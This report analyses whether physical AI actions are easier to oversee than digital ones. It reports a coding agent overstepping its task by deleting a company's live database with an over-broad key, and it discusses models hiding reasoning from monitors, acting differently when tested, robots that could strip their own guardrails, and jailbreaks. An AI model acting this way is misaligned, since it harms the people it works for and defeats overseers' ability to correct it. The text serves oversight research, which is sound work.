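# Whether Physical Actions by AI Are Easier to Oversee than Digital Ones

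## What it means to oversee a physical or a digital action

Overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means watching what it does and stepping in when its actions cause or threaten harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and measures its success by how much it reduces the frequency and severity of harm. The overseer can be a person, an institution, or a trusted piece of software that watches the AI's actions and can correct them.

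AI agents are systems that use tools, accounts and machines on someone's behalf instead of only answering questions. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, attribute the distinct risks of agents to this capacity to act on their surroundings. Agents write code and send messages, and AI systems also drive cars, move robot arms and run laboratory instruments. People disagree about whether physical actions are easier to oversee than digital ones. Those who think they are argue that matter moves slowly, obeys known physics and is hard to hide. Others reply that nobody can rehearse a physical action exactly or take it back, and that its consequences may arrive late.

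Both camps use "oversight" for four different tasks, and an overseer can succeed at one and fail at another. Foreseeing means judging what an action will do before it happens. Noticing means learning that something has gone wrong. Attributing means finding the cause of the problem, which may be the model, an instruction or a faulty machine. Correcting means stopping the action, undoing it or repairing the damage.

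### A deleted database and a heated flask

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

Nobody foresaw that the AI agent would delete the storage volume, although the command was readable and contained the word "delete". Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the agent had found a digital key on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account. The request reached Railway's servers looking like any other authenticated one. It identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, and nothing in it showed that a business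 depended on that volume.

People noticed the deletion soon, but only after it was done. Some of the rental firms could not find records for customers who had come to collect their cars, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. Attribution was partly successful. Both sides agreed on which call did the damage and which agent sent it, but they divided the blame differently. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, stressed that Railway let one call wipe a volume and its backups without asking for confirmation. Abdelwahab acknowledged that gap and also blamed the key's overly broad permissions and the agent's loose reading of its task. The agent's own explanation, as summarised in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026), was that it had guessed where it should have checked. That explanation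 is weak evidence because a language model generates an account of its reasons the same way it generates any other text.

The deletion at first seemed impossible to correct. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used carried them out at once and offered no way to undo them. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway had nonetheless recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full.

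Now suppose the same agent controls a hot plate. This is realistic, since in 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a specification that lets agents operate laboratory instruments through commands such as "set temperature". The agent sets the plate to heat half a litre of liquid to 80 °C.

An overseer can read this command as easily as the other one, but it also leaves out the most important fact, which here is what the flask contains. Nothing happens if the flask holds water, but diethyl ether boils at about 35 °C and catches fire easily, so it may set the laboratory on fire. An engineer can look up which database a volume belongs to, while a chemist can look up the contents of a flask only if somebody labelled it correctly.

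Whether an overseer notices a problem depends on where they are watching from. A 300-watt hot plate needs about seven minutes to warm half a litre of water from 20 to 80 °C, even if no heat escapes, and anyone in the room would see a flask boil over. Someone watching only the temperature reading would see it rise as ordered. Even an obvious problem can be blamed on the wrong cause. During tests of Anthropic's standard at the biotechnology company Genentech, protein samples foamed and caused errors, and researchers had to guide Claude to see that the samples were at fault, not the software.

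Switching off a hot plate takes a moment, but it does not restore what has boiled away. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) notes that physical systems usually lack an exact and easy reset. A spilled chemical or a contaminated sample may take a great deal of work to put right, or may be impossible to restore. A spill shows most clearly that noticing a harmful action and reversing it are separate tasks, because people can see the spill at once and still be unable to undo it.

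Digital actions can be irreversible, so reversibility should not be part of their definition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season from a production server and left the show unable to air.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human-oversight provision of the EU's AI Act, already requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able both to "override or reverse" its output and to bring it to a halt in a safe state. Reversal suits a database, but for a chemical reaction in a flask the safe halt matters more. Cutting the power does not always achieve it, because a reaction that gives off heat continues to heat itself.

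### Physical, digital and mixed actions

A physical action is one whose intended effect is a change in matter, such as moving a load or mixing two liquids. A digital action is one whose immediate effect is a change in data, such as editing a file or sending a message. The PocketOS deletion counts as digital even though it left people stranded at rental counters, because no person or AI intended a change in matter.

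The two definitions overlap, since software can affect physical objects only by changing some data first. When a digital action causes a physical one through a machine or a person, the two together are a mixed action. Ordering a synthesis from a chemical supplier is an example. Strictly, heating the flask is another, because a digital command causes the physical heating. The label is useful when an overseer can inspect the message before anything moves and must then look elsewhere to learn what did move. It is of little use for a robot whose model issues a continuous stream of motor commands, because there is no message that a person could read in time.

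Most of the evidence on physical actions comes from three kinds of machine. One is robots, which increasingly run on robot foundation models. Developers train these large models on broad data to turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes one prominent design, the vision-language-action model, which generates movement by predicting the next small unit in a sequence, much as a chatbot generates text.

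Driverless cars sense the road, plan and steer in a continuous loop, among people who have no say in how the cars drive. Gaube and colleagues classify supervising these cars as time-critical oversight, unlike the slow, deliberative review of a medical or judicial decision.

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the results to choose the next one. The equipment may be a mix of separate systems. At Carnegie Mellon University, for example, an agent coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras across three computers with incompatible interfaces.

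### From command to record

After the agent decides to heat the flask, information passes through several steps before the overseer learns what happened, and each step can lose or alter some of it.

The chain starts with the model, which has learned about the physical world from text and images. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert supervision. If the model is wrong about what the flask contains, every later step will carry out the wrong order as given.

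The order then goes to a driver, the software that translates between a computer and a device. In Anthropic's standard, users write facts about the machine into the driver in ordinary language, and the driver generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a vendor who restricts the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy robot arm. The driver can therefore block a dangerous order, but it can also spread a mistake, because a wrong entry misinforms every agent that relies on it. For long or fast jobs, the agent can write a script of driver commands that runs without the model reasoning at each step. An overseer who reads the agent's reasoning will find none for the time the script was running.

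The actuator, which does the physical work, comes next. Here it is a heating element, and a worn one delivers less heat than the driver specified. The material may also foam, heat unevenly or react, and none of this would appear in the commands.

A sensor turns some of this back into data, but only the part it can reach. A thermometer inside the plate measures the plate's temperature, and the temperature of the liquid above lags behind. According to *Physical AI*, a trustworthy reading also depends on the sampling rate, calibration and clock synchronisation, among other things, and even a correct estimate can arrive too late to use in control. A machine's telemetry is the readings and status reports it sends to those who watch it, and the record is the stored telemetry. A record that keeps one value a minute will miss a ten-second surge, and anyone with permission to write to the record can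 change it. Sensor tampering means making a sensor or its record show something other than what happened.

The last link is the overseer, who, according to Gaube and colleagues, must have the relevant cue available, detect it and interpret it correctly. Acting on it takes authority, skill and willingness, as well as an intervention that would still work in the circumstances. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts a similar list from earlier research, in which an effective overseer has the power to intervene, enough knowledge, command of their own faculties and the motivation to do the job properly. A tired technician at four in the morning, with a stop button and a clear display, may lack only command of their faculties. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring, and this applies whether the screen shows temperatures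 or server logs.

The path from event to record was shorter for the deleted database. There was no heater, liquid or thermometer involved, and the system that carried out the deletion could also log it. That removes several ways for the record to become inaccurate, but not all of them. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's interface made the backups look unavailable, yet Railway recovered the data. The customer was therefore misinformed for a time about an entirely digital event.

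### Error, misuse and misalignment

What an overseer should look for depends on why an action goes wrong. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, written at Google DeepMind, sort the causes by who, if anyone, means harm. In a mistake, or error, the AI does not know that its output will do damage. In misuse, a person instructs the AI to cause harm against its developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI knowingly acts against what its developer intended. (They add structural risks, which arise from the interplay of many parties with no single one at fault.)

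The flask can illustrate all three. Suppose first that the agent mistakes ether for water. Nobody is trying to deceive the overseer, so ordinary safety engineering applies. Shah and colleagues recommend testing, gradual deployment and automatic checks on actions before they run. The agent's reports may be wrong, but they are sincere, so the overseer can use them.

Suppose instead that a chemist uses the agent to prepare something illegal. The temperature is right, the telemetry is accurate and the agent has done exactly what its user asked. A better thermometer would not reveal the misuse. The overseer needs to know who is asking and what the product is for, and must watch the user, who would normally help catch errors. Shah and colleagues therefore propose controlling access by vetting users, restricting dangerous abilities and monitoring for people who try to get around the restrictions.

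An agent that pursues a goal its operators did not want poses a different problem, because it may influence the evidence its overseer sees. Shah and colleagues propose treating such a system as an untrusted insider, an idea borrowed from computer security. A temperature log that the agent could have altered then proves little, and the overseer will want a thermometer whose readings the agent cannot change.

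An AI's error, a thief's misuse of its access and sabotage by the AI itself can look identical from the outside. Abdelwahab describes the PocketOS deletion as an error, because nobody had told the agent to delete anything and it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated fault. But a thief with the same key or an agent intent on sabotage would have sent the same request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), groups unreliability and possible loss of control as malfunctions. That grouping works for a catalogue of harms but would serve an overseer badly, because it merges a case in which the AI's reports are useful with one in which they may be meant to mislead.

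Physical systems are open to the same range of problems. Perlo and colleagues distinguish deliberate from accidental harm by robots, and report that commercially available robots inherit language models' vulnerability to jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's safety training. A remedy for one problem may also worsen another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. For example, a laboratory agent that reliably does what its operator wants will also do so for a malicious operator. Anyone who claims that physical actions are "easier to oversee" therefore needs to specify which problem they mean.

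### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison between physical and digital actions has to hold the stakes equal, where "stakes" means the harm that would follow if nobody stepped in. Otherwise the choice of examples can skew the result. Comparing a dropped cup with a wiped company database makes physical actions look harmless, while comparing a car crash with a deleted draft makes them look lethal. This definition of stakes leaves out whether anyone can undo the harm, because that is a question about correction and would otherwise be counted twice.

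A fair comparison of physical and digital actions also has to hold the AI's ability constant. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as a system's capabilities pull ahead of the overseer's. A clumsy robot may be easier to oversee than a brilliant coding agent because it is less capable, rather than because its actions are physical, and that advantage would shrink as robots improved.

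Finally, the comparison should use the oversight that people actually practise in each domain. Digital work can in principle have test copies, complete logs and an undo button, but at PocketOS an agent could reach a key to the whole account, and the interface deleted data immediately. Similarly, a laboratory may have a trained chemist close enough to switch off the equipment, but not during an unattended overnight run. Practice also changes, sometimes quickly. Within days of the deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the programming interface, so by May there would have been two days to cancel the call that wiped PocketOS's database in April.

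## The case that physical actions are easier to oversee

People who expect physical actions to be easier to oversee start from properties of matter that an AI cannot change by becoming cleverer. Their case has four premises:

- Physical action is slow. A robot arm takes seconds to cross a bench and a cell culture takes days to grow, while a program can send thousands of messages in a second.
- Machines, materials and energy cap its rate. Ten robot arms can do ten arms' worth of work, whatever controls them.
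- Known physics bounds what it can do. A pump cannot deliver more liquid than its tank holds.
- Hiding it takes effort, because matter leaves traces. Heat, waste, worn parts and empty shelves remain for somebody to find.

If these four premises are right, an overseer should have a better chance of foreseeing, noticing, attributing and correcting a harmful physical action than a digital one with the same stakes. None of the authors discussed below combines the premises this way. Most of them wrote about how fast AI will change the economy or whether it could cause a catastrophe, and the inference from their work to oversight is this report's.

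### What each premise has to deliver

Slowness helps an overseer only if it comes with a warning. However long the whole action takes, the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the last chance to prevent harm must be longer than the overseer needs to notice the sign, work out what it means and act. A reaction that runs for ten hours without visible trouble and then overheats within a minute leaves the overseer a minute to respond. The time available also depends on the material. A technician who checks every two minutes gets three looks at the flask of water described earlier before it reaches 80 °C. At full power, the same hot plate would bring an equal volume of ether to its boiling point in about 40 seconds, before the technician's first check.

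The cap on the rate must be low enough for people to check the work. If a laboratory's machines can carry out at most 15 steps an hour and a technician can check 20, the technician can check every step, even if the AI becomes a hundred times more capable. This no longer holds if the AI can raise the cap itself, for instance by renting time in a second laboratory.

A physical bound on what an agent can do is less specific than a prediction of what it will do, so it can hold even when prediction is impossible. Nobody can predict where the tip of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) will be in a minute, but it cannot swing further out than the combined length of its arms. Similarly, a 300-watt hot plate cannot add more than 18 kilojoules of heat a minute, even if the agent controlling it is malicious. Such a bound protects people only if everything it allows is tolerable, and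 that much heat is dangerous if the flask on the plate contains ether instead of water.

Finally, traces must reach someone who can recognise them, by a route that the AI cannot edit, and early enough to prevent harm. A scorch mark found the next morning helps identify who or what was responsible, but it comes too late to prevent the damage. Similarly, a change that unfolds slowly over a week gives an overseer no extra chance to intervene if it produces no noticeable signs during that week.

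### The speed of the outside world

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the physical world would both slow AI and cap what it can do. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines AI that runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asks what would still hold it back. One limit is the "speed of the outside world". Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Physical laws set other limits, such as how densely engineers can pack transistors on a chip. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeats that the response time of the physical world may limit such a system.

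He is writing about the pace of progress. A month-long experiment delays a cure by a month, but an overseer can use that time only if they know that the experiment is running and what it is for. His list of slow things also includes talking to people and using existing software, so slowness in his sense does not distinguish physical actions from digital ones. He also expects some of the limits to loosen. An AI might invent a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals, and he thinks that enough talented researchers could speed up the most important discoveries in biology tenfold or more.

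Amodei's example "Pudding does not unstir" also supports the other side. It illustrates a law that no intelligence can break, but overseers cannot break it either, so when an AI makes a change of this kind, they cannot undo it. Amodei also does not treat the slowness of matter as a reason to relax. In a later essay on policy, he warns that biological risks may arrive soon and serious risks from autonomous AI not long after.

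*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, comes closer to a claim about oversight. It compares driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. Both improved through repeated practice and correction. AlphaZero needed a few hours, while the cars needed more than two decades because developers could not safely make each round of road practice much larger than the last. This is also an argument about pace, but here the delay comes partly from people checking the system. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to demand reliable behaviour in minor tasks before they trust a system with major ones. They think a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would immediately be shut down and redesigned.

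Narayanan and Kapoor also offer evidence that physical harm is easier to attribute. When a car crashes, investigators can usually connect the harm to a product failure, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still dispute what harm social media feeds have done. They add that transport has had over a century to develop safety standards, and that in the early decades of the car nobody held manufacturers responsible for safety. Some of the apparent advantage of physical systems therefore comes from long-established institutions. The damage and injuries caused by a new kind of household robot would be visible from its first day, but investigators would have no comparable history of accidents to draw on.

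The two authors do not conclude that physical actions are easier to oversee. Many of the controls they recommend, such as limiting a system's access and stopping it automatically at a set threshold, suit software as well as machines. In a 2026 follow-up, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish the slow spread of AI through the economy from the risk of misuse. A company has to reorganise before it gains much from a new tool, but an attacker can start using it straight away. The two authors therefore rely on resilience for safety, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

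### Harm that would need factories

The follow-up does support the premise about traces well. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that governments could enforce limits on nuclear weapons, at great cost, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to avoid. AI models have no such bottleneck, since the core techniques are widely known and rivals catch up within months. Biological attacks fall between these cases. An attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that written instructions do not convey, and each of these gives somebody a chance to intervene. They want better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. Both measures apply to physical materials and can work without any insight into the AI.

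In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer describes a study he led at RAND, an American policy research organisation. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI a conclusive threat of human extinction. They examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, leaving aside whether it would try.

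Their climate scenario is the clearest case of harm that requires visible industrial activity. Because extra carbon dioxide would not be enough, an AI would have to arrange the production of a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases while evading international monitoring. Three hundred megatons would fill ten million lorries carrying 30 tonnes each. More generally, the team concluded that an AI would need to control key physical systems, persuade people to help, and keep its actions hidden for long enough. Relying on people would leave more traces, since every helper is a possible witness.

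The study supports the argument less than it may seem to. Vermeer points out that the quantity of gas is smaller than the mass of plastic people make every year, so the factories would be easy to see but might pass for ordinary chemical plants. His team also judged pandemics a plausible route to extinction, and the difficulty he stresses there is reaching isolated communities, not producing anything in bulk. In Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026), the astrophysicist Martin Rees likewise says that someone building a nuclear weapon can expect detection, but a lone person in a laboratory could create a pathogen. He says he does not know how to remove that risk without intrusive surveillance.

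Extinction scenarios are a poor guide to everyday oversight, because a robot can crush a worker's hand without a factory or accomplices. The RAND study supports a narrower claim, that concealment gets harder as the required tonnage of material grows.

### Why digital actions are hard to watch

The case also rests on a comparison with digital actions, and the evidence for this part has become stronger in the past year. Digital actions are fast, and the systems that perform them are easy to copy. Someone has to buy, deliver and bolt down a second robot arm, whereas a second copy of an agent needs only more computing time. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects that there could soon be billions of AI agents that think much faster than people. Chips and electricity also limit digital work, but they already allow far more of it than people can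 read.

AI can work through text much faster than a person can review it. In a computer-security test described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), at a cost of $168. Even if nine tenths of those tokens were text the model was rereading, the rest would come to some 5.5 million words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 45 working days to read.

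In a letter to the British prime minister, reported by Inc. Russia, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, says the average OpenAI researcher directs almost six eight-hour days' worth of agent work every day, up from about half a day at the start of 2026. AISI warns that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and that mistakes missed at that stage could affect later models. Software can read as fast as other software writes, but the human overseer then depends on a second system whose errors are also hard to see.

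Volume would matter less if overseers could rely on a short, honest account of what an agent was planning. For some years they have had something like this, because many models write out their reasoning as they work, in a "chain of thought". *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) lists this text as one of five sources of evidence about a model, along with its behaviour, its internal activity, the design of its memory and training for honesty. In May 2026 AISI judged that existing techniques still worked largely well, but identified more than twenty ways they could degrade.

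By December some of that had happened. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. They have also become better at leaving specific things out of their written reasoning when a tester tells them to, although nobody yet knows how often this happens in ordinary use.

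This also counts against physical actions. If the model that plans a robot's movements stops writing down its reasons, the robot's overseer loses them too, but can still watch the arm, while a coding agent's overseer has only more data to read. This fits AISI's view, reported by the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), that monitoring is useful especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. Physical actions often meet the first condition, if the premise about traces is correct. However, AISI was testing software and did not extend the point to machines.

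### An advantage on average

A careful defender argues that, when the stakes and the AI's ability are equal, overseers will on average catch a larger share of harmful physical actions in time than of harmful digital ones. Single counterexamples do not refute this claim, though Rees's lone pathogen maker or a flask of ether that boils in 40 seconds is enough to refute the stronger claim that every physical action is easier to oversee than every digital one. Nor does the defender need all four premises to hold in every case, because a fast action may still leave traces and a well-hidden one may still be slow.

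Whether physical actions are easier to oversee on average can depend on how the actions are weighted, though. Most of what robots do is routine, like moving boxes, so if every action counts equally, physical actions are probably easier to oversee. If actions are weighted by the harm they could do, a few rare ones dominate the average. Among those, nuclear weapons and bulk chemicals support the argument, while pathogens count against it. Someone running a warehouse can reasonably weight actions equally, but a government worried about catastrophe needs to weight them by harm, and the evidence is then much more divided.

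People can also make digital actions easier to oversee by adding some of the slowness that physical actions already have. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. Railway similarly delays database deletions. But such measures make software slower, and speed is often the reason for using it. Physical actions should therefore keep their advantage longest where users of digital systems are least willing to wait.

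## The case that physical actions are harder to oversee

People who expect physical actions to be harder to oversee argue that the overseer's tools are less reliable outside software. Someone supervising a software agent can confine it to a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), rehearse its work on an exact copy of the real system, pause it, log what it does and roll back the result. These safeguards work because the agent acts on data, which computers can copy, store and restore exactly. Robots and laboratory machines have versions of each safeguard, but these rely on simulations, sensors or predictions that may be wrong, so they can't give an overseer the same guarantees.

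### How to contain a software agent

The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes the software half of this case in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI. Lee had been trying out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which required his permission to run risky commands. He often didn't understand what it was trying to do or why, got tired of approving requests, and gave it blanket permission for many common commands.

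Lee puts more trust in limits on access. Claude Code could reach only the files in its working directory. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules went further and ran each copy of the agent on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. A user who dislikes the result can delete that copy and start again. Companies already try to give employees only the access their jobs require, and Lee thinks this is easier with AI because a company can create a fresh copy for every task. Code that leaves the sandbox then goes through automatic tests, review by an experienced developer and a gradual release, perhaps to one percent of users at first.

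Lee does not conclude that physical actions are harder to oversee, and part of his argument supports the opposite view. He expects people to keep reviewing important plans before anyone carries them out, and he points out that a week spent on a factory's blueprint hardly matters when construction takes months or years. One reader replied that a sandbox works only if the agent cannot hack its way out, and human approval only if the agent cannot talk people into approving. The PocketOS deletion shows a more ordinary weakness, because the agent didn't need to break out after it found a key to the whole account.

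### The same safeguards around a machine

The nearest physical equivalent of a sandbox is a fenced workspace. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe one they built at Siemens for a walking humanoid that carries a small cube between two workstations. The space measures 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closes off most of the edge, and a light curtain, whose beams detect anyone crossing them, guards the open side.

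The curtain has to be far enough from the robot that the robot can stop before a person reaches it. An international standard gives the minimum distance as S = K × T + C, where K is a person's walking speed, set at 1.6 metres per second, T is the time the whole system needs to stop, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach in before the beams detect them. The team put T at about 1.1 seconds in the worst case, so S is at least 1.76 metres, more than the shorter side of the workspace. Most of T is the robot's own stopping time, which the team could measure but not certify. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain. A virtual machine needs no such calculation, because its isolation doesn't depend on how fast the agent works.

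Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, founders of the research organisation Convergent Robotics, warn that a capable robot with access to its own hardware might also remove its guardrails. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from the nonprofit Physical AI Safety Institute, adds that developers have good reason to run models on the robot itself, since a remote connection can lag or drop out. A model on the robot is harder to protect from tampering than one on a company's own servers.

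Physical actions are harder to rehearse accurately than digital ones. A company can run a deletion script on a copy of its database and see exactly which rows disappear, but it cannot copy a factory floor in this way. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied when a humanoid can stop without falling. They rehearsed the stops in simulation because failed trials could wreck the real robot and they could not simply place it in an arbitrary mid-stride position. They started each run from a state recorded on the real robot, and they randomly varied the simulated physics because friction, motors and delays differ between the simulator and the real machine.

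Such rehearsals can go well. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) reports a learned method that brought a simulated humanoid to a safe stop from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions. The roughly 6,500 failures did no damage because they were simulated, but the success rate does not measure how often a real robot would fall in a real factory. Alt and colleagues also expect advanced models to recognise simulated surroundings as a test, and perhaps to behave differently in them.

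A program can hold a request for as long as its overseer likes, as Claude Code did while Lee made up his mind, but a falling load cannot be paused for review. A box that slips from a gripper two metres up lands in about 0.64 seconds, less time than the Siemens robot takes to stop in the worst case. Any control meant to help with the fall must therefore be in place beforehand and act without a person. An overseer can still insist on approving the lift before it begins, but that approval covers only the planned lift, not an accidental slip.

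Logs of physical actions can also be less complete than logs of digital ones. Git, a system that programmers use to track changes, stores every edit to a program, and anyone can use that record to rebuild the program as it stood on a given day. A robot's log contains the commands it issued and its sensor readings. When Ding and colleagues timed an emergency stop, the controller's log showed that the robot took 5 to 20 milliseconds to receive the order. They needed synchronised video to learn that its body then kept moving for another 0.3 to 1.0 seconds.

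Git can also undo a bad edit, including one to a robot's software, but it cannot restore whatever the robot has cut, mixed or dropped. At Siemens, even an emergency stop could leave the object the robot was handling in an unknown condition, so somebody would have to inspect it before work resumed. Correcting the robots can also be slow. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would speed this up but would also give attackers a way in.

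Until now, AIs have needed people's help to act in the physical world, which has been a further safeguard. The previous section counted these helpers as possible witnesses, but PAISI argues that capable robots would make them unnecessary. It cites a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini told a man to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck near Miami's airport. He gave up waiting for the truck and went home. The example is weaker than it looks, because the truck's absence would have stopped a robot too. PAISI also acknowledges that, for now, an AI would find it easier to persuade a person than to use a robot.

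### When stopping is the dangerous act

Doing nothing is usually a safe fallback for software, but some machines have no safe way to stop. A drone that stops its rotors in flight falls, and a robot that freezes while carrying a pan of hot oil keeps holding it over whatever is below.

Industrial safety engineering developed around machines that become harmless when they lose power. The emergency stop on a fixed robot arm opens a pair of heavy-duty switches, and the arm halts. Ding and colleagues cite a reference system in which this pair of switches has a calculated rate of 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. A walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone. It has to stay powered and balanced, so its safety depends on the same software that makes it walk, and nobody has established a failure rate for that software. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive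 gap".

Stopping a two-legged robot faster is not always safer. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but mid-step it generally has to put its foot down first, and stopping too abruptly can tip it over.

Sun and colleagues ask of each moment, "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" They define V(x) as the probability that a stop begun in state x (the robot's position and motion at that instant) ends in a stable standing posture within a time limit. The robot must also stay inside a safe set throughout, which is the set of states in which it has not fallen or hit anything it shouldn't. A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least α, a threshold the operator chooses. If α is 0.99, the operator accepts up to a 1% chance that a stop from that state fails.

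A neural network estimates V(x) while the robot works and triggers a stop when the estimate drops below α, while the robot can still stop safely. Raising α causes more needless stops, and lowering it lets the robot enter more states from which a stop would fail. The operator can adjust α, but the estimate still comes from a network trained on simulated falls.

Real robots do often stop safely. The Siemens team cut their humanoid's communications in four ways, three times each, and every time it stopped within 1.3 seconds and stayed balanced. But twelve trials are too few to show that it is reliable, because a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still have a 28% chance of passing them all. Standards are only starting to address the problem. IEEE (2025), an engineers' association, found that most existing standards assume that a robot is fixed in place or stays upright without active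 control. ISO, the international standards body, is drafting one for industrial robots that need active control to balance.

The difficulty does not affect every machine, since cutting the power works well for fixed arms and many wheeled vehicles. Stopping can also do damage in software, for example if a bank's computer halts after taking money from one account but before paying it into another. Databases have long handled this by treating the two steps as one and cancelling both if either fails, but there is no equivalent remedy for a robot stopped with one foot in the air.

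### One fault, many machines

Defenders of this view accept that a single robot's failure usually stays local, but they worry more about fleets, because robots that run the same model can make the same mistake at the same moment. Suppose that each of a thousand cars stalls once in a thousand days on average. If the cars fail independently, about one stalls each day, and a tow truck can deal with it. If a shared fault causes every stall, all thousand cars stall together about once in a thousand days. The average number of stalls is the same in both cases, but the second will overwhelm an overseer who has prepared for the first.

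Something like this happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, reports that more than a hundred of Baidu's driverless taxis froze at once and trapped passengers for up to two hours. The frozen taxis were roughly a tenth of the company's cars in the city. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) adds that some stopped in the fast lane with traffic passing on both sides, and that there were collisions but no reported injuries.

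The police gave the cause only as a "system failure", according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Zhu Xichan of Tongji University thought a communication breakdown was more likely, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. A later column on 凤凰网科技 says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were, as programmed. If so, the outage shows the danger of cars sharing a connection and a fallback. It is not evidence that cars with the same driving model misjudge the same scene together, although the result on the road would look much the same.

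In San Francisco, the shared weakness was human oversight. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that during a blackout in December 2025, the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, treating them as four-way stops. The cars sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed, and so many did this at once that a backlog formed. For example, if 20 people each took 30 seconds to answer a request, they would handle 40 a minute. If 400 cars sent requests within the same minute, the last would wait about ten minutes in the road. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages.

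In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car that pauses in a lane of moving traffic has not reached a safe fallback. He also noticed that some of the stranded Waymo cars were blocking others, so a remote assistant might have to free them in a particular order. City officials complained that police and emergency crews had to move the cars themselves.

Shared software also has an advantage, since one update can repair every car. Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that gives its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, which also means they rely less on human confirmation. China's government suspended new permits after the Wuhan failure, but in July *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that the government was authorising robotaxis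 again. A draft Chinese national standard would require cars to manage with their own systems when communications or remote assistance fail. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles, wants regulators to go further and demand proof that fleets could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

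Copies of a coding agent also share a model, and a flaw in it can spoil thousands of programs at once, so shared failure distinguishes physical from digital actions less than it first appears to. The difference is mostly in the cleanup, because an engineer can stop a thousand programs from one desk, while a thousand stalled cars have to be physically moved off the road.

### Messages, leaks and payments

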